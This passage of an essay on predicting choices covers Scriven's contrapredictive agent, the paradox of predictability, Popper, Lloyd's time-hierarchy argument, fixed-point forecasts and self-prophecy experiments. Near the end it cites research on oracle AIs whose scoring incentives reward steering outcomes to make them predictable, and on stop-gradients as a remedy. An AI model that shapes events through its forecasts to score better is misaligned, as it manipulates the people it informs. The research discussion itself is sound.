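- The agent receives the forecast but doesn't reverse it, perhaps because it has no wish to or because it breaks down.

Which assumption to give up depends on the case. Askell notes that most people take the halting problem to show that the perfect predictor is impossible. In the grandfather paradox, where a time traveller tries to kill his own grandfather, they usually conclude that the attempt must fail.

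A predictor that gives the wrong answer may still be able to work out the right one. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) describes a predictor that prints 0 whenever no answer would be correct. Anyone who knows this rule, including the predictor, can work out that a contrary agent will then output 1. Printing 1 would still be wrong, because the agent would output 0. *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens, 2022) adds that the predictor can store the correct forecast in memory, as long as it doesn't reveal it.

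Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, uses this point to argue that the diagonal argument does little to rule out predicting people. Alice can write down what Bob will do and seal it in an envelope for him to open afterwards. She could also send him an encrypted forecast and withhold the key until he has acted, so that he can check that she didn't change the forecast. Aaronson thinks that if she were reliably right, Bob's view of himself would probably change as radically as if he had known the forecasts in advance.

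Aaronson once wrote a program that asked people to press G or H in any order and tried to predict the next key from patterns in the earlier ones. It was regularly right about 70 per cent of the time. If it had displayed each forecast first, a contrary user could have made every forecast wrong by pressing the other key. The users' habits would have been just as regular, but seeing the forecast would have let them react to it.

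### Scriven's contrapredictive agent

The diagonal argument became a topic in philosophy largely because of Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). Scriven calls an agent contrapredictive if it values surprising the predictor more than the difference in value between its best and worst options. If the red is worth 8 to you and the white 10, as before, you are contrapredictive when surprising your friend is worth more than 2. If it is worth 3, you will order the red when she predicts the white, because 8 + 3 is more than 10, but if it is worth only 1, you will order the white even though she predicted it.

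Scriven's agent doesn't have to hear the forecast, because it can work it out. He assumes that the agent is rational and able to take any of its options, that it is contrapredictive, and that it knows all the predictor's information and has time to work out what follows from it. Applied to the wine, his argument goes:

1. Suppose your friend's information about you implies that you will order the white, and that you will in fact order it.
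2. You have the same information, so you can tell that she will predict the white.
3. Surprising her matters more to you than the difference between the wines, so you order the red.
4. This contradicts the first step. So her information implies either a false forecast or no forecast at all.
5. So she can't rationally predict your order from it.

Scriven thinks this is more serious than the familiar problem that announcing a forecast can change what you do. A psychologist can avoid that problem by keeping the forecast secret, but secrecy doesn't help if no forecast can be made. He compares the result to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that every formal system of a certain kind has formulas it can't prove, though a stronger system may prove them. Similarly, learning more about you makes new forecasts possible, but if you learn the same things, you can defy those forecasts too.

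The argument depends heavily on the assumption that you know everything the predictor knows. Scriven accepts that a predictor with secret data, or an expert with a skill nobody can copy, can succeed, but only while the data or skill remains a mystery. David Lewis and J. S. Richardson objected in 1966 that you and the predictor may not both have time to finish your calculations. Scriven also notes that an agent with n options can defy at most n − 1 predictors at once. If the only wines are a red and a white, and one friend predicts you will choose the red while another predicts the white, one of them will be right.

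He offers an experiment to show that he could defy any forecast. Someone announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an omniscient psychologist would have predicted. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched her predictions is only about one in a thousand.

The experiment shows that Scriven can defy either word when someone says it to him, but not that he could defy an omniscient psychologist who kept quiet. If the guesser was about to say "left", the psychologist would know this and know that Scriven would react by turning right. So she would predict "right", and the announced guess would never match her forecast.

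### MacKay on what the agent ought to believe

Donald MacKay, who wrote about the same puzzle from 1960 onwards, was more interested in what the agent could believe. He claimed that a forecast can be true as long as the agent doesn't know about it, yet not be one the agent ought to believe. For example, if your friend's folded napkin says "white" and you will order the white without reading it, she is right to believe what she wrote. But if you are contrary, you would be mistaken to believe it, because you would then order the red.

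Scriven says his conclusion is stronger than MacKay's, because it rules out even inferring a forecast, but that it holds under narrower conditions.

MacKay built a theory of free will on his claim. According to Rummens and Cuypers, he held that a forecast is true only if it would stay true regardless of whether the agent was told it or believed it. He concluded that no statement about a future human action is true or false in advance, even in a deterministic universe. Rummens and Cuypers find this notion of truth highly implausible, because it allows a forecast to be true only if the action doesn't depend on some of its own causes. What you have heard and believe is among the causes of your order. "The glass will still be on the table at nine" can be true even though a knock to the table would have made it false.

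MacKay's more modest claim doesn't depend on this theory of truth, but it has little force when the diner isn't contrary. If you would order the white whether or not you read the napkin, you and your friend can both correctly believe the forecast.

### The paradox of predictability

In a deterministic universe, the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intellect that knew the forces and positions of everything in nature could calculate the whole future. If such an intellect had to feed its forecast into the light box, it seems the forecast would have to be both right, because the intellect has made no mistake, and wrong, because of how the box works. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

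The light box is a deterministic machine that anyone could build, so determinism itself doesn't rule it out. Ismael points out that any system that can compute a function with two values can be programmed to behave this way. Most authors therefore conclude that the problem is with the intellect, but they disagree about what is wrong with it.

Rummens and Cuypers distinguish two kinds of predictor. An external predictor stands outside the universe and doesn't affect it. An embedded predictor is part of the universe, so its forecast is a physical event with its own causes and effects. Let P be the forecast that an embedded predictor prints and A the agent's later action. The state of the universe at the start fixes both. For the forecast to be correct, a third condition has to hold:

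P = A.

This may be incompatible with the first two. If the agent reads the forecast and reverses it, then A = not-P, so a correct forecast would require P = not-P, which is impossible. An external predictor makes a separate forecast, P\*, which isn't one of the events in the universe. It can work out what P and A will be and set P\* equal to A.

The distinction also shows where Scriven's argument fails. He concluded that the available information implies no true forecast. Rummens and Cuypers reply that in a deterministic universe, complete information always implies what the agent will do. But the embedded predictor can't produce that conclusion without making it false. An agent could not defy an external predictor, because its prediction, P\*, is by definition whatever the agent does.

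Rummens himself later wrote that it is unclear what powers an external predictor is supposed to have, and that this is probably a good reason to drop the idea. But the main point doesn't require a predictor outside the universe. The bystander who watches "red" go into the light box is inside the universe, and her silent forecast is correct because the box doesn't react to it.

### Explanations from the laws of nature

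Ismael has proposed two explanations of why the intellect fails. In *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016), as Dorst reports, she argued that the laws of nature only summarise events and don't govern them. Dorst compares such laws to a melody, which consists of its notes and doesn't cause them. If the intellect calculates correctly from the true initial state and its forecast is still wrong, the rules it used don't fit everything that happens, so they weren't the laws. On the opposing view, the laws already exist when the intellect makes its forecast, and Dorst thinks this makes it a mystery why the intellect can't know them.

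By 2019 Ismael had turned to a different explanation, that nothing inside the universe can know the universe's complete state. In Newton's physics, knowing many past events isn't enough to predict what happens next, because another body might always be exerting a force, and no amount of observation can rule that out. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so some events that can affect the light box when it flashes are too far away to have affected the predictor when it made its forecast.

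Dorst objects that this relies too heavily on knowledge, since the intellect might guess the complete state correctly. In his example, Avi guesses the laws and the state of the universe at some past time. Her colleague Trey plans to calculate what her guess implies about a light box and feed the result into the box. If he succeeds, her guess must have been wrong, however she arrived at it. Dorst finds it bizarre that a plan for the future could prevent her from being right about the past. He also points out that Ismael's standard for knowledge is so strict that nobody could know there are no gold cubes heavier than 100,000,000 kilograms.

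Dorst therefore defends Ismael's earlier view. The explanation works only if there are no facts yet about what the box will do, so he has to deny that future events already exist. He accepts that this looks incompatible with some of our best physical theories.

Avi's failure has a simpler explanation, which doesn't require the future to affect her guess. Her guess, Trey's calculation and what the box does all follow from the true past state. No possible state leads to a correct guess, a correct calculation and a working box that reverses the result, because the three together are contradictory. So if Trey calculates correctly and the box works, the true state was one that led Avi to guess wrongly.

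Garrett and Joaquin argued in 2021 that the paradox needs no explanation beyond the logical impossibility. Dorst grants that an explanation may not be necessary, but he would prefer one, just as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true. He also admits that nobody asked for a further explanation of Turing's result.

Ismael's 2019 paper gives another answer, which doesn't depend on the complete state of the universe. The past affects which light flashes only through the forecast, so the predictor would have to predict its own forecast first, then revise the forecast in response, and so on. This better explains what happens with an ordinary light box. You know enough about the box to predict it perfectly when someone else feeds it a forecast, and you fail only when the forecast is your own.

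### Whether the paradox is about computability

Victor Gijsbers argued in "The Paradox of Predictability" (2021) that the similarity to Turing's proof is more than an analogy. According to Rummens, Gijsbers constructs a case in which undecidability, the lack of any procedure that can settle a question, plays an essential role, and then claims that undecidability underlies every example of the paradox.

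Rummens accepts the case but not the general claim. With a predictor that prints 0 by default, everyone can work out both the forecast and the action, so nothing is undecidable. The light box supports his view, since a child could work out what it will do. Rummens also thinks Gijsbers's example relies on artificial conditions and shows little about how people predict each other.

The paradox also doesn't refute determinism. It shows only that if the past fixes an action, it doesn't follow that someone could correctly announce the action to the agent. Scriven reached a similar conclusion despite the mistake in his argument. He thought determinism should mean that we can explain actions by exact laws, which we could do after the event even when we couldn't predict them.

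The paradox doesn't establish free will either. Rummens and Cuypers point out that a machine without a will can defy forecasts, and that you can freely help a neighbour mend his shed even if someone correctly predicted that you would. They suggest only that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over forecasts they hear. For example, you might go against a forecast after learning that someone was using it to manipulate you.

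Nayakar and Srikanth go much further and argue that free will is uncomputable and involves something beyond physics. Their proof doesn't support this, because its rebel R is a computer program.

### How this bears on the crowding-out thesis

Askell compares the diagonal argument with the claim that deliberation crowds out prediction, and proposes instead that deliberation limits prediction. On her view, if an agent is free to choose, it won't always be possible to predict what the agent will do, even with full information and an agent that doesn't choose at random. This is weaker than the crowding-out thesis because it allows agents to accurately predict many of the choices they are deliberating over, but stronger because it also applies to predictions by other people.

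In her example, researchers have a machine that predicts people with 99 per cent accuracy. When their subject, Bob, is told that he is at least 50 per cent likely to do something, he doesn't do it, and when he is told that the chance is lower, he does. The machine is 99 per cent accurate about Bob when he hasn't seen its forecast, but he defies any forecast it shows him. Some other agents would leave a forecast that gives probabilities correct even after seeing it.

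As worded, Askell's claim is too strong. A second machine with full information could watch Bob read the first machine's forecast and predict, without telling him, that he will do the opposite. The limit applies to predictors whose forecasts affect Bob. Askell notes that it may not be surprising if prediction often fails in such cases.

The two subjects overlap if Bob is also the predictor. Joyce holds that being likely to do something is never a reason to do it. Askell replies that Bob might enjoy acting against his own predictions, in which case it isn't a mistake for him to consider them.

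Suppose the red is worth 8 to Bob, the white is worth 10, and defying his own forecast is worth an extra 3. If he is sure that he will order the white, the red is worth 11 and the white only 10. If he is sure that he will order the red, the white is worth 13 and the red only 8. So his expectation about his order affects which wine he should choose, and Spohn's premise that such expectations play no part in choosing is false for him.

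Bob also can't confidently forecast his own choice and then act on these values without proving the forecast wrong. This resembles the weak thesis, on which a deliberator can't be certain what she will choose, but Bob's case depends on his taste for defying himself. Someone without that taste could be sure of ordering the white and then order it.

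## How much computation it takes to predict oneself

Even an agent that doesn't try to defy predictions needs time and memory to make one. If predicting what you will order at a restaurant takes longer than choosing it, you will have chosen before the prediction is ready. Karl Popper thought that limits of this kind stop any machine from fully predicting itself. Later authors have used limits on computing time to explain why people feel that their choices are open.

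### Popper's calculating machine

Popper argued in a two-part 1950 paper, "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics", that a calculating machine can't predict its own future, even with perfect knowledge of the laws of physics. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács distinguishes a physical obstacle from a logical one in Popper's argument.

The physical obstacle is that the machine must store a description of its present state to calculate a later one. Writing the description changes the machine's memory, so the description is out of date as soon as it is complete, and correcting it changes the memory again. If the machine has 1,000 memory cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, a description that can distinguish all its possible states takes up all 1,000 cells and leaves none for the calculation. A second memory wouldn't help, because the machine would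 then have to describe that memory too.

Time causes a similar problem. Suppose the machine starts with a complete description of itself, spends F steps on a forecast and then D steps on a decision. If it forecasts by simulating everything it is about to do, step by step, the simulation has to cover both the forecasting and the deciding. F would then have to be at least F + D, which is impossible if the decision takes any steps. The machine can avoid this by simulating only the decision, but then it goes through the whole decision once before making it.

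The logical obstacle comes from Gödel's theorem. Popper considered whether the machine could predict that it will later answer a mathematical question about the consistency of its own information. He thought it couldn't, because no procedure available to the machine settles the question. This part of the argument is weaker, because an engineer could program the machine to display an error message whenever it receives such a question, and then anyone could predict the message.

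The physical obstacle applies to predicting the machine's complete state, but predicting a choice rarely requires that much. Krumm and Müller (2021) point out in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* that astronomers predict a gas planet's orbit from Kepler's laws without tracking its molecules. Similarly, if only 30 of the machine's 1,000 cells affect which wine it orders, it can copy those 30 and have plenty of room left.

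Popper also had an argument about precision. *The Open Universe*, a London Review of Books review of his later book on the subject, explains that a vanishingly small difference in the present can lead to an indefinitely large difference later, so nobody can say in general how accurately they must measure the present to predict the future. This makes it hard to predict the weather or a brain, but it matters less for a digital machine predicting itself, because each cell holds either 0 or 1 and the machine can copy it exactly.

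Takács defends a stronger conclusion with the example of Peter, who reads a forecast of his own decision on a screen. The forecast follows from the laws of nature and the state of his brain, but reading it changes his brain, so the calculation no longer describes him. Takács concludes that Peter can never predict his own decision with certainty. But a change in his brain needn't change his decision, just as reading the napkin needn't change what a diner orders.

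### The race between predictor and agent

Scriven's contrapredictive agent works out the predictor's forecast for itself and then does the opposite, so it has to finish the predictor's calculation before it acts. In 1966, Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that Scriven had made two assumptions that may not be compatible. The first is that the predictor has enough computing power to finish her calculation, because otherwise her failure shows only that she was too slow. The second is that the agent has enough to finish copying that calculation. These assumptions may conflict because the computing power each party needs depends on how much the other calculates.

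Suppose your friend is trying to predict your order and you are trying to defy her. To simulate you she needs 10 more steps than you have, and to simulate her you need 10 more steps than she has. Three cases are possible:

| Steps your friend has | Steps you have | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | She finishes and you don't, so she is right |
| 500 | 1,000 | You finish and she doesn't, so she has to guess |
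| 505 | 500 | Neither of you finishes, so she has to guess |

If she has p steps and you have a steps, you can both finish only if p is at least a + 10 and a is at least p + 10. Together, these conditions require p to be at least p + 20, which is impossible.

Lewis and Richardson use the name "Compatibility Premise" for the assumption that you and your friend can both finish your calculations. They think it is easy to accept by accident, because "both can do enough calculation" has two meanings. It can mean that each of you could do enough to finish against any given opponent, which is true, or that you could both do enough against each other, which doesn't follow. Similarly, each of two people can name a larger number than any the other has named, but they can't both have named the larger number.

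They say that they can find no reason to accept the premise, and that they have a good reason to reject it because it leads to Scriven's conclusion. They don't prove that it is false in every case, and their argument would not persuade Scriven, who accepts the conclusion. The arithmetic above is more persuasive, because simulating someone who is simulating you will usually take more steps than she takes.

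Scriven could try giving the agent as much time as it needs, so that it never chooses until it has either copied the forecast or found that the predictor can't finish. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then have unlimited time too. If either finished, the other could eventually finish as well, and the Compatibility Premise would be true after all. So without that premise both would calculate forever, which they don't accept as possible even in principle. (Scriven's own agent had a deadline anyway, so it would have to be unlimited in speed rather than time.)

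Their objection refutes Scriven's claim that there could be an agent whom no predictor can predict, but they accept that for every predictor there is some agent who can defeat her, as the diagonal argument also shows. The objection doesn't apply when your friend says her forecast aloud, because you can then just order the other wine, without calculating anything.

The statistician I. J. Good also related the problem to speed in a short note, "Free will and speed of computation" (1971). If you and your friend both have a minute, the faster of you can compute more steps. Whether you can escape prediction therefore depends on who is predicting you, since you might be faster than your friend but not faster than a computer. A fast enough predictor can always succeed by waiting until you no longer have time to react, but a forecast made a moment before you speak is hardly a prediction. If the predictor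 has to commit to a forecast a minute earlier and you learn what it is, being faster no longer helps the predictor.

### Why no general method is faster than deciding

The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies these limits to an agent predicting itself, whether or not it wants to defy the prediction. He considers "deciders" that answer yes or no to a problem. Because some computations never finish, he gives each decider a deadline of T steps and counts no answer by then as a no, much as a dog that hasn't decided to flee by a certain point has to fight.

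If a decider must answer within T steps, anyone can find out its answer by simulating it for T steps. Lloyd shows that no general method can do this much faster. Suppose the deadline is 1,000 steps, and someone claims that a method M can predict any decider's answer to any problem in at most 900 steps.

1. Build a decider G that works like the rebel program R, with M as the predictor. G takes a decider's description and reverses M's forecast of what that decider would answer if given the same description.
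2. Running M takes G at most 900 steps. If copying the description and reversing the answer take another 50, G finishes within 950 steps and meets its deadline.
3. So M should be able to forecast what G answers when given its own description.
4. G reverses that forecast, so M is wrong about G.

The same argument rules out any method that takes at most 950 steps, but not a slower one. If M takes 5,000 steps because it uses five steps to simulate each step of a decider, G misses its deadline. Missing the deadline counts as no, so M can correctly forecast no.

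Lloyd takes this argument from Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who proved the first version of the time hierarchy theorem in 1965. The theorem says that computers given enough extra time can solve problems that no program could solve within the old limit. Forecasting every decider that has T steps is a problem of this kind. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that a program can compute G's reversed answers in a number of steps proportional to T². For a deadline of 1,000 steps, that is a multiple of a million steps. Later versions of the theorem need much less extra time.

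Lloyd concludes that "it is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". He is comparing numbers of steps, so a faster computer can still finish its forecast before G answers. If it runs ten times as fast as G, it can take 5,000 steps while G takes 500. Lloyd imagines a computer simulating someone's brain faster than the brain works, and presenting her with her decision before she reaches it. The theorem is therefore a bigger obstacle to predicting yourself than to predicting others, because you can't speed up your own thinking to get ahead of your decision.

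### The worst case and ordinary choices

The theorem is about the worst case. A method that predicts every decider correctly must be slow for at least some of them, but it could be fast for nearly all the others. For example, a method that takes 5,000 steps to forecast G could take 10 steps to forecast a decider that always answers yes. Lloyd usually states this carefully, as when he says that some decisions must always be unpredictable but not all. But he also says that anyone who wants to predict our decisions has to put in, on average, at least as much effort as we do. The proof doesn't establish this, because it sets no lower limit on the average effort.

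The same problem affects the "Turing test" in his title, which a decider takes to find out whether it is likely to believe that it has free will. It has four questions:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I simulate, at least in part, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A thermostat is a decider, but it is too simple to simulate itself. Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system could meet all his criteria. Anyone who answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe she has free will. Lloyd says anyone who answers yes to all four is lying, but a diner who says yes to the last question may only mean that she can usually tell what she will order. The theorem is consistent with this, because it rules out only a method that works for every decision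 and is always faster than deciding.

Lloyd describes a choice that was easy to predict. For years he and his wife had lunch at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time and then always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. Until he chose, he felt that anything was possible. His wife knew what he would order without simulating his thinking. He had the same evidence and could have made the same forecast with little computation, so the theorem can't explain why his order felt open to him.

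You can easily predict many choices in one of these ways. Suppose a list has forty wines and judging each one takes 100 steps, so choosing carefully takes 4,000 steps.

- If you have ordered the house red on nine of the last ten visits, you can look up that record in a few steps and forecast the house red with about 90 per cent confidence.
- If you have a rule of ordering the cheapest white, you only need to read the prices.
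- If one wine is worth 10 to you and you know that none of the others can be worth more than 8, you can forecast your order without judging the other thirty-nine.

If you have an obvious best option, the same information lets you both predict your choice and make it with little computation. You could order the wine worth 10, and you would have no reason to keep reading the list. But you can also predict from habit, in a second, what you will probably order without knowing which wine is best, and then you can still have good reason to spend ten minutes on the list.

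A forecast also takes less computation if it can sometimes be wrong. Lloyd notes that any method of predicting decisions in advance must sometimes fail, but that better methods can fail less and less often. He also cites Cristian Calude and Michael Stay's result that most programs either stop quickly or never stop, though a few run for a very long time before stopping.

Showing that ordinary choices take a lot of computation to predict would require evidence about typical deciders. Stephen Wolfram has suggested that human behaviour is computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out what a person will do without simulating nearly every detail of how they get there. Adding up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 is reducible, because you can calculate 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500 instead of doing 999 additions. Wolfram strongly suspects that the brain as a whole has no such shortcut, but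 he offers this as a conjecture, and Lloyd's lunches show that at least some human choices do have one.

Krumm and Müller make a related conjecture about how a computer can reproduce a program's outputs, rather than how fast. They propose that for most programs, any computer that can reproduce the outputs of every program must use some form of step-by-step simulation. They allow for exceptions, such as inefficient programs that a computer can easily shorten, and they have not been able to prove the conjecture or settle how best to state it.

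Krumm and Müller think speed is irrelevant to free will, and illustrate this with a cook, John, who chooses among thousands of breakfasts. On some mornings he thinks of his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Scientists scan his flat the night before and lock a computer that simulates him in a safe. If its answer matches his breakfast, Krumm and Müller see no reason why he would be less free if the computer finished before breakfast rather than after. They think it matters whether the simulation had to include his thoughts about his wife. That seems right about freedom, but someone who wants to predict a choice needs the answer before the choice is made.

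The computation it takes to predict yourself helps explain why deliberators are often uncertain what they will choose. But it doesn't support the strong thesis, because someone still working out which wine is better can have a credence about which one she will order, as in the Riesling and Chablis case.

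## Forecasts that remain correct after they are announced

A friend who has to announce either "red" or "white" can't be right about a diner who always orders the other wine. But she could announce a probability instead, such as a 60 per cent chance that you will order the white. Let p be the probability she announces and f(p) the chance that you order the white after hearing it. Her forecast is correct if

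f(p) = p.

A value of p that meets this condition is called a fixed point. It takes many dinners to tell whether your friend has found one. If she announces 60 per cent on a hundred evenings and you order the white on about sixty of them, her forecast is correct even though you heard it every time.

### When a correct forecast must exist

At least one fixed point exists if f is continuous, which means that its graph has no jumps. The graph fits in a square with the announced probability along the bottom and your chance of ordering the white up the side. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right corner contains every point where the two are equal. The graph starts on the left edge, where every point is on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, where every point is on or below it. An unbroken curve between those edges must meet the diagonal somewhere, and f(p) =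 p wherever it does.

To prove this, let g(p) = f(p) − p. Then g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 0, because f(p) lies between 0 and 1. A continuous function takes every value between any two of its values, so g must be 0 for some p. This result is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem, which Arntzenius used to prove that a deliberator's credences have an equilibrium.

Suppose you are mildly contrary: if your friend announces a probability p that you will order the white, you order it with probability f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. You order it 90 per cent of the time if she says there is no chance of it, and 30 per cent of the time if she says it is certain. Her forecast is correct when p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625, or 56.25 per cent.

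She could find this figure without knowing f, as long as she repeats each forecast often enough to see how often you then order the white. If she first announces 0.9, you order it 36 per cent of the time. If she then announces 0.36, you order it 68 per cent of the time, and announcing 0.68 brings the rate down to 49 per cent. Each error is 60 per cent as large as the one before, so her forecasts approach 0.5625.

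A strict contrarian, like Bob in Askell's example, orders the white exactly when p, the announced probability that he will order it, is below one-half. The graph of f jumps from the top of the square to the bottom without meeting the diagonal, so any probability your friend announces to him will be wrong.

A conformist tends to do what the forecast makes likely. If f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. Your friend will be right if she says that you certainly won't order the white, that the chances are even, or that you certainly will.

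### Prices and election polls

Economists first used this argument to defend the social sciences. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton drew attention to self-fulfilling prophecies, and some people concluded that nobody could publish a correct prediction about a society that would react to it. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon's paper on election polls both used Brouwer's theorem to answer them.

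Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that Grunberg and Modigliani modelled the market for a commodity. Suppliers act on a published price forecast P, and their actions affect the actual price p, so p = R(P) for some function R. If R is continuous and the prices are bounded, there is a forecast that equals the resulting price, so that R(P) = P. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is making a correct private prediction.

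An election poll works the same way. Suppose a candidate would get 56 per cent of the vote if people expected an even race, but some voters side with the underdog, so she loses half a point for every point above 50 that a poll gives her. If a pollster publishes 56 per cent, she gets 53. If he publishes 54, she gets 54, and the forecast is correct.

However, the pollster needs to know how voters will react. If they only half believe him, so that she loses a quarter of a point for each point, the correct forecast is 54.8 per cent. Palacio-Vera makes the same criticism of the price model, in which the correct forecast depends on how much suppliers believe it. There may therefore be a correct forecast that no forecaster can find.

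### Whether people's reactions are continuous

The proof also assumes that reactions are continuous, although votes come in whole numbers. In an electorate of 1,000, no candidate can get 54.83 per cent of the vote. This problem is minor, because rounding to the nearest voter changes the result by at most 0.05 percentage points, and a poll stated to the nearest percentage point can still be correct.

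A large group of voters who all change sides at the same published figure would matter more. Suppose 450 of the 1,000 always vote for the candidate, 450 always vote against her, and the other 100 vote for her only if the poll puts her below 50 per cent. She then gets 55 per cent after any poll below 50 and 45 per cent after any other, so no published figure is correct. But if these 100 voters switch at different figures, spread evenly between 45 and 55 per cent, her support falls gradually as the published figure rises, and a forecast of 50 per cent is correct. Whether a correct forecast exists can therefore depend on how much voters differ, which a pollster would have to investigate.

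In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work using a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* claims that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence them. No single forecast is correct for a strict contrarian, so "accurately" has to mean something weaker here. For example, your friend could toss a coin each evening to decide whether to announce a 49 or 51 per cent chance that he orders the white. A strict contrarian would order the white after every 49 and the red after every 51. He would then order the white about half the time, which matches her average forecast,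 but each forecast would be badly wrong for that evening.

With only one diner, your friend's uncertainty about you can smooth out the reaction, as differences between people do when there are many diners. Suppose you order the white only if she announces a probability below some limit, and she thinks your limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. If she announces 0.5, she will still think there is a 0.5 probability that you will order the white, because your limit is as likely to be above 0.5 as below it. Someone who knew your limit exactly couldn't sincerely announce any probability. Better information about you would therefore make it harder to tell you a forecast, but no harder to write one down without showing you.

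### What it costs to randomize

People who maximize expected utility are likely to have jumps in their reactions, because they take the better option however small its advantage. Suppose the white is again worth 10 to you and the red 8, and that surprising your friend is now worth 3 multiplied by the probability she gave to the wine you didn't order. If she announces a probability p for the white, then:

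U(white) = 10 + 3(1 − p) = 13 − 3p

U(red) = 8 + 3p

The white is better if p is below 5/6, and the red is better if it is above. If you always choose the better wine, and always choose the same one when they are equally good, no forecast is correct.

If your friend's forecast is exactly 5/6, both wines are worth 10.5, so you could leave the choice to a random device. If the device selects the white with probability 5/6, the forecast is correct. On the graph, randomizing fills the gap at 5/6 with a vertical line, which has to cross the diagonal. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can consult them, use randomization for the same purpose.

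Randomizing at 5/6 doesn't lower your expected utility, but you have no reason to choose 5/6 over any other probability, so your friend is relying on you to cooperate. The correct forecast is also the worst one for you to hear, because it leaves you the least to gain from surprising her. If she had announced 0, you could have ordered the white and got 13, and if she had announced 1, you could have ordered the red and got 11.

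Someone who cares only about proving forecasts wrong gives up much more by randomizing. A strict contrarian can make every forecast wrong by at least one-half, but if he tosses a fair coin when he hears "50 per cent", that forecast becomes correct. The forecaster must also be unable to predict the coin. If she knows how it will land, she knows which wine he will order, and "50 per cent" is no longer what she believes.

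Grofman (1974), in *Rational choice models and self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies*, argues that both kinds of prophecy are compatible with a model in which people maximize expected utility, and that their actions can still be predicted probabilistically. The wine example is consistent with this if the friend keeps her prediction to herself. If she announces it, it can be correct only if you randomize in the right way.

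### Choosing among several correct forecasts

When people conform to forecasts, a forecaster may not be able to decide what to announce on accuracy alone. If you are the conformist with fixed points at 0, 1/2 and 1, your friend could make you certain to order the white by announcing 1, or certain not to by announcing 0, and she would be right either way. If she knows how you react, she is partly choosing your wine.

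The fixed point at one-half is also unstable. If she announces 0.6, you order the white 64.8 per cent of the time, and if she then announces 0.648, you order it about 72 per cent of the time. If she keeps revising her forecast to match your behaviour, it approaches 1, or 0 if she starts from 0.4. A small initial error can therefore determine which wine you order, even though she is only trying to predict what you will do.

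Palacio-Vera calls people who act as they expect others to act "trackers", and those who do the opposite "hermits". In a bank run, people are trackers, withdrawing their money because they expect others to. A trusted forecaster could therefore correctly predict either a run or no run. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect others to use it are hermits. Palacio-Vera argues that with enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe her. With only trackers, a correct public forecast may be possible even when a correct private one isn't, but only if people fully believe it.

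Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't solve the problem. The Brier score, a common method, penalizes a forecaster who announces probability p by (1 − p)² if the event happens and by p² if it doesn't. Forecasters with no influence on the event minimize their expected penalty by announcing their true credence. But with the conformist, a forecast of 0 or 1 has an expected penalty of 0, while a forecast of one-half has 0.25. All three forecasts are correct, but your friend has an incentive to make you predictable by announcing 0 or 1.

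This incentive can even make her announce an incorrect forecast. With the mild contrarian, her expected penalty is 0.9 − 2.4p + 2.2p², which is lowest when p is about 0.545. If she announced that, you would order the white about 57.3 per cent of the time, so her forecast would be too low. Her expected penalty would be 0.2455, slightly less than the 0.2461 for the correct forecast of 0.5625. A reader commenting on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that such a forecaster gains both from being more accurate and from making the outcome more predictable.

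Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, discuss the same problem for an oracle AI, which makes predictions and can influence the world through them. A stop-gradient is an instruction, used during training, to ignore one of the ways a change would affect the score. If your friend ignored her influence on you and treated your chance of ordering the white as a given number f, her expected penalty would be f − 2pf + p². This is lowest when p = f, so she would settle only on a fixed point. She would still have no reason to prefer the fixed point that is best for you.

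### People who forecast their own conduct

When people forecast their own behaviour, they hear the forecast before they act. In 1980, the psychologist S. J. Sherman published three experiments on whether this changes what they do. He asked some people to predict whether they would agree to a request, and later compared their responses to the actual request with those of people he hadn't asked for a prediction. Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999), in *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, give these results:

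| Request | People in the experiment | Agreed without predicting | Predicted they would agree | Agreed after predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an essay against their own opinion | 36 | 67% | 29% | 33% |
| Sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone | 52 | 68% | 44% | 42% |
| Collect money for the American Cancer Society for three hours | 91 | 4% | 48% | 31% |

The forecasts were off by 38, 24 and 44 percentage points for people who had made no prediction, but by only 4, 2 and 17 points for the people who made them. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing".

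The results resemble those of a conformist, but they don't measure f, because Sherman compared people who made a prediction with people who didn't, rather than assigning people different predictions and seeing how their behaviour changed. People also tended to predict that they would do the respectable thing. Being asked may have reminded them what that was, in which case the forecast itself had no effect.

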